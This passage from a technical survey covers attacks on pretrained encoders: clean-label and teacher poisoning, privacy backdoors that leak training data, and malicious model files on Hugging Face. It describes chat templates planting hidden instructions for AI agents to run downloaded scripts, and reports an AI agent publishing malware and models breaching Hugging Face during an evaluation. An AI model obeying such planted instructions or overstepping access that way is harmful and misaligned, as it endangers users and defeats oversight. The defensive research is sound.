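*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (Lei, Yang and Zhang, 2026) proposes a defence intended to avoid this loss of accuracy. It combines two public encoders, tuned on adversarial images, with a third encoder that the developer trains on clean local data. Each encoder has its own head, and the system gives more weight to the more confident predictions.

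The table shows averages over 11 public encoders, all pretrained on CIFAR-10. The attack was untargeted and could change each pixel value by up to 10 out of 255.

| Student's task | Clean accuracy, undefended | Clean accuracy, defended | Accuracy under attack, undefended | Accuracy under attack, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 objects | 82.63% | 82.51% | 52.03% | 73.13% |
| House numbers | 66.41% | 94.59% | 13.11% | 86.97% |

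An earlier defence, Gen-AF, raised accuracy under attack from 35.58% to 62.28% but cut clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%. The new method is clearly better in this respect, although much of its large gain on house numbers probably comes from the locally trained encoder. A developer with enough data to train a good encoder has less need for a public teacher. The new method also requires running three encoders for every input.

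### Poisoning the student's small dataset

Sometimes the attacker cannot alter the input they want the student to misclassify, for example because a guard may be watching people approach a face-recognition camera. The attacker can instead plant an image in the student's training data, perhaps by posting it online where the developer will collect it. This is the feature-collision poisoning mentioned earlier, and unlike poisoning before release, it does not alter the teacher.

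Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, designed poisoned images that a human would label correctly. Let t be the image to be misclassified, such as a particular photograph of a fish, and b an ordinary photograph of a dog. The attacker finds the poisoned image

p = argminₓ ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖².

The first term gives p the features of the fish, the second makes it look like the dog, and β sets the balance between them. A person labeling the training data sees a dog and correctly labels it "dog". To fit this example, the head must assign the fish's features to "dog", so it is likely to misclassify the original fish photograph as a dog.

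Shafahi and colleagues trained a new head on a frozen InceptionV3 encoder using 900 dog images and 900 fish images. They ran the attack on 1,099 test images, adding one poisoned training image each time, and it succeeded every time. The student gave the wrong class a median probability of 99.6%. Average clean accuracy fell by only 0.2 points from 99.5%.

The perfect success rate depends partly on dataset size. The head had 2,048 weights to fit 1,801 training examples, so it could classify all of them correctly, including the poisoned image. Shafahi and colleagues say that attackers should not expect 100% success in general. However, the small datasets typical of head-only training make the attack easier.

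Training the whole network is much harder to poison than training only the head. Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a small network already trained on CIFAR-10. When they added one poisoned frog with the features of an airplane, training changed the early layers until the frog's features moved back among those of other frogs. The airplane's features did not move, and the network still classified it correctly. With a frozen encoder, training can only move the head's boundary, which shifted by an average of 23 degrees in the dog and fish experiment.

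The attacker blended a faint copy of the target image into many different poisoned images to keep their features close to the target's during full training. With 50 such images and a copy at 30% opacity, about 60% of attacks made the network classify a chosen bird as a dog. Attacks on airplanes succeeded 70% of the time when the target was an unusual image that the network already classified with little confidence, and 53% of the time when it was chosen at random.

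The attacker still needs to use the same encoder as the developer. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) points out that two images with similar features in one encoder may have very different features in another. When the teacher is public, the attacker can avoid this problem if they can identify or guess which teacher the developer will use before training starts.

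Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, made the attack more reliable by using several poisoned images whose average features lie close to the target's. This improved success under full training by 26.75% over the best earlier method and made the images 12 times faster to produce. They also designed poisoned images using several photographs of the same object, such as views from different angles. This improved success on new photographs of that object by more than 16% without additional poisoned images, so the attacker does not need to know exactly which photograph the student will see.

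## Teachers altered to leak the student's training data

The attacks described so far make a student misclassify inputs, but a tampered teacher can also make the student leak its private training data. If a skin clinic trains a student on photographs of its patients, the student's weights retain traces of the photographs, even if the photographs never leave the clinic's computers. An attacker who tampered with the teacher's weights beforehand can make these traces much clearer, then recover them if the clinic publishes the student or lets outsiders query it.

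### How a training step copies an input into the weights

Consider one neuron in the teacher, with input x, weights w and bias b. Its output is

h = max(0, w·x + b).

Suppose a training example makes this output positive, and let g be the rate at which the loss rises with h. The loss then has the gradient gx with respect to the weights and g with respect to the bias. One training step with learning rate η changes them by

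Δw = −ηg x and Δb = −ηg.

Both changes contain the same factor, so dividing one by the other gives Δw/Δb = x. The attacker knows the weights they released, so they need only the weights after the step to calculate both changes.

For example, let x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), η = 0.1 and g = 20. The weights change by (−0.4, −1, −1.8) and the bias by −2. Dividing the weight changes by the bias change gives x. If x held the brightness of three pixels, the attacker would have recovered the image.

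Ordinary training blurs this record because many examples activate the same neuron and their changes add up. If a second input, (0.8, 0.1, 0.3), activated the neuron in the same step with the same g, the total changes would be (−2, −1.2, −2.4) and −4. Dividing the first total by the second gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.6), the average of the two inputs. After thousands of steps, the result is a mixture of a large part of the dataset.

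### A trap that fires once

Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, prevent the blurring with a "data trap", a neuron that activates on one input and then never again. The attacker sets the neuron's bias so low that very few training inputs activate it.

If the trap in the example above starts with weights (1, 1, 1) and a bias of −1.5, it fires only when the three numbers add up to more than 1.5. The first input adds up to 1.6 and fires it, while the second adds up to 1.2 and does not. The training step changes the weights to (0.6, 0, −0.8) and the bias to −3.5. No input with values between 0 and 1 can now make the output positive, so the trap receives no further gradient and keeps its copy of the first input until training ends.

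In general, once the trap has captured an input x̂, its output for a new input x is

max(0, w·x + b − ηg(x̂·x + 1)).

The trap stays shut if x̂·x + 1 is positive, which is always true for inputs without negative values, and if g is positive and large. The attacker makes g large by amplifying the trap's output until it overwhelms the student's class scores. The random weights of the developer's new head then determine which class scores highest. The trap shuts if that class is wrong, because g is then positive. If the class is right, g is negative, and the trap opens wider and captures a useless mixture.

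If there are C classes, the trap shuts with probability 1 − 1/C, which is 80% for five classes and 99% for 101. Replacing the head therefore makes the attacker lose some traps but does not stop the attack.

Transformers need a more elaborate trap because they process a text or image in pieces, and a simple trap might capture single words from several different sentences. Feng and Tramèr used the teacher's first attention layer to average all the pieces of an input, and built groups in which every trap responds to the same average. Each trap in a group captures the piece at a different position, so together they record the whole input.

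### What the traps recovered

Feng and Tramèr tested three kinds of teacher, with a developer who fine-tunes every layer:

- A small fully connected network with 64 traps, trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. Most of the recovered pictures were indistinguishable from the originals.
- A vision transformer (ViT-B/32), fine-tuned on the object photographs of Caltech 101. The recovered pictures were recognisable but grey and reduced in size.
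- BERT, fine-tuned to sort questions into 50 types. The paper lists 16 recovered questions from one run, including "how is easter sunday's date determined?" Most were readable in full, though some ended in stray words and one was a jumble of several questions.

The traps recovered dozens of examples in total, a small share of the data. The question dataset has 5,452 training examples, so 16 is about 0.3% of them. But leaking 16 medical records would still be serious for the people concerned.

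For the transformers, the attacker needed the student's final weights. Query access was enough only for the small network, where the attacker recovered a picture with fewer than 10,000 queries. An attacker with only query access must be able to send arbitrary numbers as input and see the student's scores.

The traps reduced the student's accuracy. On Caltech 101, the tampered vision transformer reached 82.6%, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary one. Feng and Tramèr suggest that an attacker could compensate by tampering with a larger model. They left out runs in which traps failed to shut and ruined the student. To make such failures less likely, they mostly used fewer traps than the task had classes, so a five-class student would probably leak only a few examples.

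The training algorithm may matter too. Feng and Tramèr used plain gradient descent, which changes each of a neuron's weights by the same multiple of the corresponding input value. Adam, a popular alternative, scales each weight's step separately, so simple division would no longer recover the input.

### Testing whether a record was used

In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record tries to learn whether the student trained on it. If the student trained only on a clinic's cancer patients, confirming that a person's record was in the training data would reveal their diagnosis.

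Even with an unaltered teacher, a student can reveal which examples it was trained on, because a model tends to be more confident about those examples. In *Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning in the Wild*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fully fine-tuned a small ResNet on three image datasets. Their attack ranked a random training image as more likely to have been used in training than a random unused one 95–99.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They trained for 50 passes on half or less of each dataset, which probably increased memorisation.

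Wen, Marchyok and colleagues (2024), in a separate paper also called *Privacy Backdoors*, showed that a poisoned teacher makes membership much easier to infer. Their attacker has a set of target records and some other data similar to the developer's. For image models, the attacker trains the teacher to minimise

α × (average loss on the other data) − (1 − α) × (average loss on the targets),

where α sets the balance between the two. The minus sign makes the teacher unusually bad at the targets. If the developer then trains on a target, the loss on it falls sharply, and otherwise it stays high. For language models, Wen and colleagues found it more effective to make the teacher memorise the targets. Fine-tuning strengthens the memory of those in the developer's data and weakens the others.

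The table shows the share of used records that the attacker correctly identified while wrongly flagging 1% of unused ones. The attacker could query the student and see its scores, but not its weights:

| Developer's data | Teacher | Ordinary teacher | Poisoned teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CLIP | 2.6% | 13.1% |
| CIFAR-100 | CLIP | 5.9% | 16.4% |
| ImageNet | CLIP | 18.8% | 50.3% |
| Wikipedia text with added personal records | GPT-Neo | 4.9% | 87.4% |
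| Medical notes with invented patient records | ClinicalBERT | 2.4% | 93.3% |

In the ImageNet test, the attacker had 1,000 targets, and the developer trained on a random half of the dataset. With about five false alarms, the poisoned teacher would let the attacker identify about 250 of the roughly 500 targets used in training, compared with 94 for an unpoisoned teacher. The student's accuracy barely changed, falling from 74.95% to 74.79%.

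The text results are less relevant to replaced heads because those models kept their original word-predicting heads. The GPT-Neo test included each personal record ten times, which makes memorisation easier. But the poisoning also exposed records the attacker had not targeted. The attacker identified 66.4% of these in the GPT-Neo test, so someone without an exact list of targets could still benefit.

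An attacker may also want to learn properties of the whole dataset, such as whether it includes people from a certain group. *Manipulating Transfer Learning for Property Inference* (2023) describes how to craft a teacher whose students reveal such properties through their weights or through queries.

### What a frozen encoder prevents

A data trap stores its copy by changing the encoder's weights. If the developer freezes the encoder, only the new head can retain information about the data. Freezing therefore protects against data traps, although it helps many misclassification backdoors persist. Zou and colleagues likewise found that membership inference became steadily less accurate as they froze more of the network.

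The head can still leak. When a linear head trains on one example with feature vector v, its weights for class c change by

−η(p꜀ − y꜀)v,

where p꜀ is the predicted probability of the class and y꜀ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The bias changes by −η(p꜀ − y꜀), so the same division recovers v. The attacker can then use the public encoder to search for an input with those features. However, every example changes the head, so the blurring returns. A five-class head contains only about as many numbers as five feature vectors.

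Training examples blur together less when the dataset is small. *Reconstructing Training Data From Real World Models Trained with Transfer Learning* (2024) describes a two-stage attack on heads with one hidden layer, trained on the fixed features of an unaltered public encoder. The attacker reconstructs feature vectors from the head's weights and then turns them back into images. *Securing Transfer-Learned Networks with Reverse Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) also studies reconstruction from students with frozen encoders, using training sets of 10 to 40 images.

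A poisoned teacher makes the head leak more about its training data. When Wen and colleagues trained only the head on ImageNet, the attacker identified 32.4% of the targets used in training, compared with 2.4% for an ordinary teacher. The poisoned teacher's rate was lower than the 50.3% it reached under full fine-tuning, but well above an ordinary teacher's rate under either training method. Poisoning also lowered the accuracy of the student with the retrained head by about three points.

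Feng and Tramèr designed an encoder with one feature that is zero for every input except a chosen record. The new output layer's weights on that feature change only if the record is in the training data.

LoRA weakens some data-leakage attacks but not others. In Wen and colleagues' GPT-Neo test, it reduced the share of identified records from 87.4% to 32.6%. But *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) found that LoRA made essentially no difference to an attack on federated learning, in which several parties train a shared model and send their updates to a server. The attacker added a separate trainable layer to capture the data, so it did not matter how the parties trained the later layers. *MineGrad* (2026) also concerns attacks that reconstruct training data from the gradients of LoRA fine-tuning.

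### Extracting text from generative models

Later attacks on generative models recover far more data than the traps did. In *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models with 3 to 32 billion parameters to repeat a user query from their training data when given a special instruction. After a developer fine-tuned a model on private data, the same instruction made it repeat the developer's queries instead, so the attacker needed only to send prompts and read the answers.

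In realistic tests, the attack recovered up to 76.3% of 5,000 queries word for word. This rose to 94.9% when the attacker knew every word that began a query. Some of this leakage would occur without tampering. In one comparison, a 7-billion-parameter model leaked 39.6% of the queries with the backdoor and 9.1% without it.

The attack relies on the developer training the model to predict the queries as well as the answers, which several popular tools do by default. Training on the answers alone should remove much of the risk. The attack also needs a model that can write text, so it would not work on a classifier with a new head, which outputs only class scores.

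Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, put the attack in the program code that accompanies some models. During fine-tuning, the code finds secrets such as passwords and account keys and makes the model memorise them. With LoRA fine-tuning, the attacker later recovered over 98% of the planted secrets exactly. Recovery was 99.75% when the malicious updates could change the last 14 layers, but 0% when they could change only the output layer. This suggests that an output layer alone stores such secrets poorly, though the test used a text generator's original output layer rather than a replacement.

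### Differential privacy as a defence

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the result of training. Let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record, and let M be the training algorithm, including its random choices. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means the student would have been almost as likely to turn out the same way without the record. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε is 1, but nearly 3,000 when ε is 8.

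The usual method, DP-SGD, shortens any example's gradient that exceeds a fixed length, sums the gradients and adds random noise to the sum before each training step. Its privacy guarantee holds whatever weights the teacher starts with, so it also limits what a tampered teacher can record.

Many developers have chosen a large ε because they thought the differential privacy guarantee was too pessimistic. The guarantee accounts for an attacker who sees every training step and a record that affects a weight no other record touches. Feng and Tramèr deliberately create such a weight with their single-record feature. They calculated that an attacker who could only query the finished student could reach 64–73% of the permitted ε, even with a frozen encoder. With ε = 8, this could change the attacker's odds that the record was in the training data by a factor of about 300, which gives the record little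 protection.

The calculation compares the student's scores before and after training. A developer who attaches a random head would not normally let an outsider query the untrained version, so a real attacker might learn less.

With differential privacy, a smaller ε gives better protection but often makes the student less useful. Zhang and colleagues found that differential privacy reduced data extraction but also substantially reduced performance. They also found that training for longer could make the leak worse. In Li and colleagues' tests, an ε of 4 stopped the theft completely but removed over half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

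*TriShield* (2026), which proposes a different defence for federated learning, estimates that adding enough noise lowers performance on language tasks by 5–20%. It also argues that limiting the size of updates does not stop the attack in *From Efficiency to Leakage*, because the attack's updates are no larger than ordinary ones.

Differential privacy also requires training code that the developer can trust. Li and colleagues point out that malicious code supplied with a model could detect DP-SGD and switch it off during training.

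## Malicious files and false provenance on model hubs

An attacker who has tampered with a teacher still has to get a developer to download it. In their 2017 BadNets paper, Gu and colleagues examined how hard this would be by looking at the Caffe Model Zoo, then the most popular source of pretrained image networks. The Zoo was a wiki page listing 39 models, each with a link to its description and a web address for its weights. Some descriptions also gave a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that changes if the file does.

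Gu and colleagues found 22 linked descriptions with no hash. The hash for Network in Network, a popular image model, did not match the file users received. Its page had 49 stars and 24 comments, none of which mentioned the mismatch. This suggests that users would be unlikely to notice an attack. Gu and colleagues suspected that the model's author had updated the file and forgotten to update the hash, so the mismatch is not evidence of an attack.

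An attacker could have replaced a model file by breaking into the server that stored it or by tampering with a download over an unencrypted connection. A hash check would reveal either replacement. It would not help against someone who edited the wiki to point to a malicious model, because that person could also supply a matching hash.

A malicious download may run code on the developer's computer when a program loads it, for example to steal passwords, or its weights may contain a backdoor. Protection against malicious code often does not protect against backdoors in the weights.

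### Pickle files

PyTorch has traditionally stored weights with pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and these instructions can call Python functions. An attacker can add a call that starts another program when someone loads the file. The weights can be genuine, so the model may work normally afterwards.

The security company Rapid7 found pickle-based weight files on Hugging Face that installed remote access trojans, which let an outsider control a computer. Ars Technica's *Hugging Face, the GitHub of AI, hosted code that backdoored user devices* (2024) reported that another security company, JFrog, had found roughly 100 models that performed hidden actions when loaded, though most appeared to be harmless demonstrations by researchers or curious users.

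Hugging Face checks pickle files against a list of dangerous functions. Such a scanner can miss dangerous functions that are not on the list and files that it cannot read properly. ReversingLabs found two malicious models compressed in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why the scanner did not flag them. PyTorch's standard loading function could not open them either.

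PyTorch's weights-only mode is stricter because it permits only the operations needed to rebuild weights. It has been the default since version 2.6. Pluto Security's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in HuggingFace Transformers via Config Injection* describes CVE-2025-32434, a security flaw in earlier versions that let a crafted file run code even with this mode on. PyTorch 2.6 fixed it.

### Repositories with their own code

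Some models have unusual layers that the standard libraries do not include, so their repositories supply Python code to build them. Hugging Face's Transformers library normally does not run this code unless the developer sets the option `trust_remote_code` to true. The code then runs with all the permissions of the developer's account. Li and colleagues' attack on private fine-tuning data, described earlier, used code of this kind.

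In autumn 2026, someone used this option to install cryptocurrency miners. Antipov (2026), in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts. The repositories were disguised as small test versions of the language model Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on GPU servers. If the user allowed remote code, the malware ran before any model loaded. Some versions also opened a connection that let the attacker control the server.

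The most popular repository, with 28,412 downloads by 28 October, contained no model. Total downloads exceeded 32,000, but this is not the number of infected servers, since one server can download a file repeatedly and many users would not have allowed remote code to run. Pluto Security estimated that the attacker's main wallet had received about $5,000. The researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one computing cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later.

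JFrog reported a smaller campaign on 24 November. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), an AI agent published a fake Llama model containing code that stole passwords and access keys. The agent tested the model on its own machine and uploaded its own secrets to Hugging Face, including an OpenAI key and a database password. Nobody has identified the person directing the agent.

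The fake Llama model carried the malicious code in Python files and again in two pickle files. PyTorch's current default would block the pickle files, but the Python files could still run if the developer had allowed remote code. Five hours later, the same account published a fake Mistral model with no weights, so a pickle scanner had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim.

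### Flaws in loading libraries

Leaving `trust_remote_code` off should prevent a repository from running its own code. In 2026, researchers disclosed several flaws that broke this promise.

Pluto Security found a vulnerability in the Transformers library that let a model's configuration file trigger code from another repository. In March 2025, the library began to support downloading faster code for its attention layers from the hub. In later versions, the configuration file, which normally lists details such as the number of layers, could set an internal option that named any repository as the source. The library then downloaded and ran that repository's code without the user's approval. An attack could therefore work even if the model's weights were harmless and its repository contained no code.

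The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 to 5.2.x on computers that had the optional `kernels` package installed. Version 5.3.0, released in March 2026, fixed it by ignoring the internal option when it appears in a downloaded configuration and requiring `trust_remote_code` for attention code from outside an official Hugging Face collection.

Hugging Face released the fix ten days after Pluto Security's report, but the CVE entry appeared 81 days later. Until then, the only public notice was a brief mention in the release notes. Nearly three months after the fix, vulnerable versions still made up about 23% of weekly installations. Pluto Security demonstrated the attack with a text generator, but the faulty code also read other models' configurations, so developers who adapted text encoders such as BERT were probably exposed too.

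Zafran Security found related flaws in Diffusers, a Hugging Face library for models that generate images, video and audio. As Zaban and Shani (2026), in *FaceHugger*, explain, the library checked for custom code in one step and loaded it in another. The attacker had to make the second step find code that the first had missed, and there were several ways to do this:

- The loader accepted a particular file name that the check did not recognise as custom code.
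- The library fetched the configuration first and the other files in a separate request. An attacker who changed the repository in the roughly 0.3 seconds between them could add code after the check.
- A developer could combine a model from one place with loading code from another repository, which the check did not examine.

Diffusers 0.38.0 fixes these flaws by checking for permission at the point where the code loads. The flaws do not directly affect image classifiers, but Zaban and Shani found a similar timing problem in Transformers. After a developer inspects a repository's code and allows it to run, the library may fetch a newer version that appeared moments later. It prints a warning but still runs the new code. Specifying an exact version prevents the substitution.

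Tokeniser files are a risk too, along with configuration files and loading code. CSO Online's *Hugging Face Transformers RCE flaw enables stealthy compromise via AI model configs* (2026) reports that HiddenLayer, another security company, got code to run by making small changes to a tokeniser file. Pluto Security therefore recommends loading models in an isolated environment without access to passwords or the internet, whatever safety options the library offers. Isolation limits what malicious code can steal, but a backdoor in the weights stays in the student after the developer moves it elsewhere.

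### What safetensors prevents

Safetensors is a file format that stores weights without code. The file begins with a list of the name, shape, number type and position of each tensor (array of weights), followed by the raw numbers. The loader copies these numbers into memory and never executes them, so the format removes the danger that pickle creates.

The format's loader also rejects any file that its listed tensors do not fill exactly, as Düzgün (2026) notes in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*. An attacker therefore cannot add a program after the weights, although this is possible in GGUF, a format popular for chat models.

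An attacker could still hide a program in a model's weights. Düzgün cites EvilModel, a 2021 study that stored malware in the low bits of a network's weights. ResNet-50 has 25.6 million weights, usually stored in 32 bits each. Replacing the lowest eight bits in each would make room for 25.6 megabytes and change a typical weight by less than 0.004%. But loading the file would not start the hidden program, because something else on the computer would have to extract and run it.

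Safetensors does not protect against malicious code in other files. A repository can combine safetensors weights with a Python file that steals passwords, and attackers could exploit the flaw in Transformers with only a configuration file.

The safetensors format also does not protect against backdoored weights. A BadEncoder attack produces an encoder whose weights have the same names and shapes as those of a clean encoder, and saving them in safetensors preserves the backdoor exactly. A loader that checks the file's structure does not detect the backdoor because it does not test how the student classifies images.

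### The November scan of Hugging Face

On 26 November 2026, Düzgün scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face, including 226,310 with GGUF files (Faisal, 2026, *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*). The scan found five malicious models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads by the next day. Hugging Face counts downloads rather than people, so the headline's "2400+ victims" is only an upper limit on the number of infections.

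All five were chat models in the GGUF format. A GGUF file usually contains a chat template, a small program that turns the conversation into the model's input text. Two of the models had a Windows trojan attached after the weights, in a part of the file that ordinary loaders do not read. Their templates added an instruction to start every answer with a command that, if the user entered it, would extract and run the trojan.

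In the other three models, whenever the user's message contained "What is", the template added a hidden instruction for an AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) points out that loading these files did not by itself infect a computer. A person or an agent had to run the command. KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found that Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. Nobody knows how many computers the attackers infected.

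The same tricks would not work on an image classifier, which has no chat template and cannot print commands. But if someone builds a reward model from a chat model and keeps its template, a malicious template could add text to the answers being scored, though neither campaign tried this.

### How developers get the wrong model

In May 2026, a repository called Open-OSS/privacy-filter imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter model. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), the repository copied OpenAI's documentation almost word for word but added instructions to run a script, which installed a password stealer on Windows. It became the top trending repository and recorded about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer believes the attacker inflated these figures. Of the 667 accounts that liked the repository, 657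 had names that fit one of two patterns that looked automatically generated.

An attacker can also claim a plausible name before the real model exists. One account in the November scan had created 12 empty repositories named after expected releases, such as Qwen4-27B. Someone who searched for the new model on release day might have found the attacker's version first.

**Abandoned account names.** Code usually identifies a teacher by its owner's account name and the model's name. If the owner deletes or renames their account and the hub lets someone else take the old name, the new owner can publish a different model at the same address. Any program that still uses that address will download the new model. The hub can prevent this by never reassigning old names, and a developer can avoid it by keeping a private copy of the teacher.

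An account's current name is weak evidence of who published a model. The account behind the fake Llama and Mistral models changed its name between publishing the two, but its internal identification number stayed the same.

Copies of a malicious model can remain available after the original is removed. On 29 November, KIberblick found one of the five chat models still available on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its hash matched that of the malicious file on Hugging Face. A copy of the fake Qwen2 model also remained on Hugging Face under another account after the original was gone.

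Converting a model to another format creates another copy of it. Gu and colleagues noted in 2017 that tools could convert Caffe models for at least six other software frameworks, so one malicious teacher model could spread well beyond Caffe's users. A converted file has a different hash even when its weights are unchanged, so the developer cannot use the hash to check it against the publisher's original.

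The attacker uploaded the two models with a hidden trojan on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then added the malicious instructions on 26 November. Someone who inspected the template on the first day would have found nothing wrong, but a program that always fetched the newest version would later have received the malicious one. Most of the projects that Yasmin and colleagues examined did not specify a version, so they would have been exposed to such a change.

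An attacker might also update a model through its real publisher's account. In December 2023, Lasso Security found exposed access tokens for more than 600 accounts, including accounts of Google, Meta and Microsoft, according to *Some Models Pose Security Risk*. The article also describes a flaw in Hugging Face's service for converting models to safetensors, a format meant to make them safer to load. An attacker could have used the service's trusted account to propose changes to other people's repositories and replace their models.

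A break-in at the hub could expose every publisher's models. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reported that intruders entered Hugging Face's internal systems in July 2026 and stole credentials, but that the company saw no evidence of tampering with public models. OpenAI later said that its models had carried out the attack during an evaluation.

### Which incidents concern classifiers

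Most of the models used as bait in 2026 were text generators, but some of the methods would also work on a developer who wants a teacher for a classifier:

| Incident | Models involved | Relevance to classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter | An imitation of an OpenAI model | High, since any repository can tell users to run a script |
| Fake Qwen2 | Text generators | High if the developer allows remote code |
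| Fake Llama and Mistral | Text generators | High if the developer allows remote code or loads pickles unsafely |
| Five GGUF models | Chat models | Low, since the attacks need a chat template and a text output |
| Flaw in Transformers | Models loaded with the library | High for text encoders, and for image encoders loaded the same way |
| Flaws in Diffusers | Image, video and audio generators | Low, except for the related timing flaw in Transformers |

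### Backdoored weights in the wild

In each of these campaigns, the danger came from code or from commands that someone had to run. None of the incidents is a confirmed case of backdoored weights harming a user of a public hub. Shen and colleagues did put backdoored text encoders on Hugging Face, but as a labelled demonstration.

The November scan provides little evidence of how common backdoored weights are. ThreatRoundup reports that the scan examined 572,184 chat templates without running any models. Düzgün's tool looks for malicious templates and hidden bytes, and it leaves the weights unchanged when it cleans a file, so a backdoor in the weights would survive the cleaning.

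Victims might also fail to recognise an attack. An administrator can notice a cryptocurrency miner because it uses processor time and connects to outside servers. A backdoored student's wrong label can look like a routine mistake, since even a classifier with 95% accuracy gets one ordinary input in 20 wrong. To connect an error to the teacher, someone would have to suspect the trigger and test it on a student built from a clean copy of the teacher.

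On the other hand, criminals may prefer malware. A password stealer can be useful on almost any computer, whereas a backdoored encoder is useful only if someone deploys a suitable student model and the attacker can send it triggered inputs. The lack of a confirmed case in these reports fits both explanations, so it does not show whether backdoored weights are rare or hard to notice.

### What each check proves

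Developers can check a model in several ways before using it, but each check answers a narrow question:

| Check | What a good result proves | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file matches the one from which someone computed the hash | Whether that original file was safe |
| Digital signature | The holder of a certain key signed this exact file | Whether the signer is honest and knew what the weights contained |
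| Pinned version | The repository's files are those of the chosen version | Whether that version was safe |
| Hub scanner | The scanner recognised no threat in the files it examined | Whether there is a new threat, or one in the weights |
| Model fingerprint | The model probably derives from a known family | Whether someone altered it later |

A hash is most useful when it comes from somewhere the attacker does not control, such as the publisher's own website. SHA-1, which the Caffe Model Zoo used, is no longer secure because researchers can construct two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. An attacker could prepare a harmless file and a malicious one this way, offer the harmless one for inspection, and later substitute the other. Nobody has a practical way to construct such a pair for SHA-256, the usual choice today.

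Signatures add evidence of a file's origin. The publisher uses a secret key to sign the file's hash, and the developer verifies the signature with the matching public key. Gu and colleagues recommended signatures for model repositories in 2017. Signatures make it harder to replace a model on a compromised server, unless the attacker has also stolen the secret key. But the developer must know which public key belongs to the real publisher, because the owner of a lookalike account can sign files with their own key. An honest publisher can also sign a teacher without knowing that poisoned training data has given it a backdoor.

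Pinning a version protects against later changes, including the brief substitutions that Zaban and Shani describe. It works best when the developer has inspected that version first. A developer who had pinned one of the trojan-carrying chat models on 25 November would have avoided the malicious template but kept the trojan in the file. A pinned repository can also refer to code in a second repository that the developer has not pinned.

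Hub scanners catch known malware, but attackers have repeatedly evaded them. Antipov reports that Hugging Face's scanners, supplied by Protect AI and JFrog, missed the fake Qwen2 model because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, not harmful behaviour in ordinary Python code. KIberblick says that Hugging Face's virus scan covers only files smaller than 2 gigabytes. This limit excludes many chat models but not most classic teacher models. ResNet-50's weights, for example, take up only about 100 megabytes.

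Fingerprints can help when a model's documentation is missing or false. According to CSO Online, Cisco's Model Provenance Kit compares a model's weights, tokeniser and structure with those of more than 45 known families. It could expose a model that falsely claims to derive from BERT. But a backdoored copy of BERT does derive from BERT, so a correct match does not rule out tampering, and testing the model's behaviour is a separate task from inspecting its weights.

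Official guidance can help developers choose checks, but following it does not certify a model as safe. MITRE, a US non-profit organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue of cyberattack methods, and ATLAS, a similar catalogue for AI. ThreatRoundup files the fake Llama and Mistral campaign under ATT&CK's entry for compromised software dependencies and development tools. Defenders can use this classification to decide which activity to look for, such as a model server uploading files to a hub, but not to determine whether a particular teacher has a backdoor.

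NIST, the US standards agency, runs a national database of software flaws and publishes a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that includes poisoned models. Developers can learn from a database entry that a library needs updating, but the entry may be late or imprecise. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-4372* (2026), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists every Transformers version before 5.3.0 as vulnerable, while Pluto Security traces the flaw to version 4.56.0. Updating the library also doesn't fix a teacher model whose weights have been poisoned.

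OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security advice, lists supply-chain weaknesses and data and model poisoning as separate risks in its 2025 top ten for language-model applications. It recommends checking hashes and signatures because published models rarely come with strong proof of their origin. This advice also suits classifiers, but a pretrained model with a valid signature and a matching hash can still contain a backdoor.

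## Detecting and repairing a compromised teacher

Finding a backdoor in a teacher's weights requires examining how the model behaves. Most tools for this are designed for finished classifiers with known classes. A tool that tests each class for a suspicious trigger can't test a latent backdoor's target class, because that class doesn't exist in the teacher, and it can't be used on a self-supervised encoder, which has no classes.

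The developer also lacks the attacker's poisoned examples, so they can't use methods that search training data for unusual items. The student is often the first model in which the trigger produces a wrong label, and even then a class-by-class search can reveal the attack only if the student has the target class.

### Reconstructing the trigger from a student

Neural Cleanse, a detector from 2019, looks for shortcuts. In a backdoored classifier, a small sticker is enough to move any image into the target class, whereas moving images into other classes usually means changing much more of the picture. For each class t, the defender searches for the smallest patch that sends clean images there, by minimising

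average of ℓ(g(f(A(x))), t) + λ Σ m.

As in the latent backdoor, A(x) is the image with the patch added, and the mask m marks the pixels that the patch covers. The second term penalises large patches.

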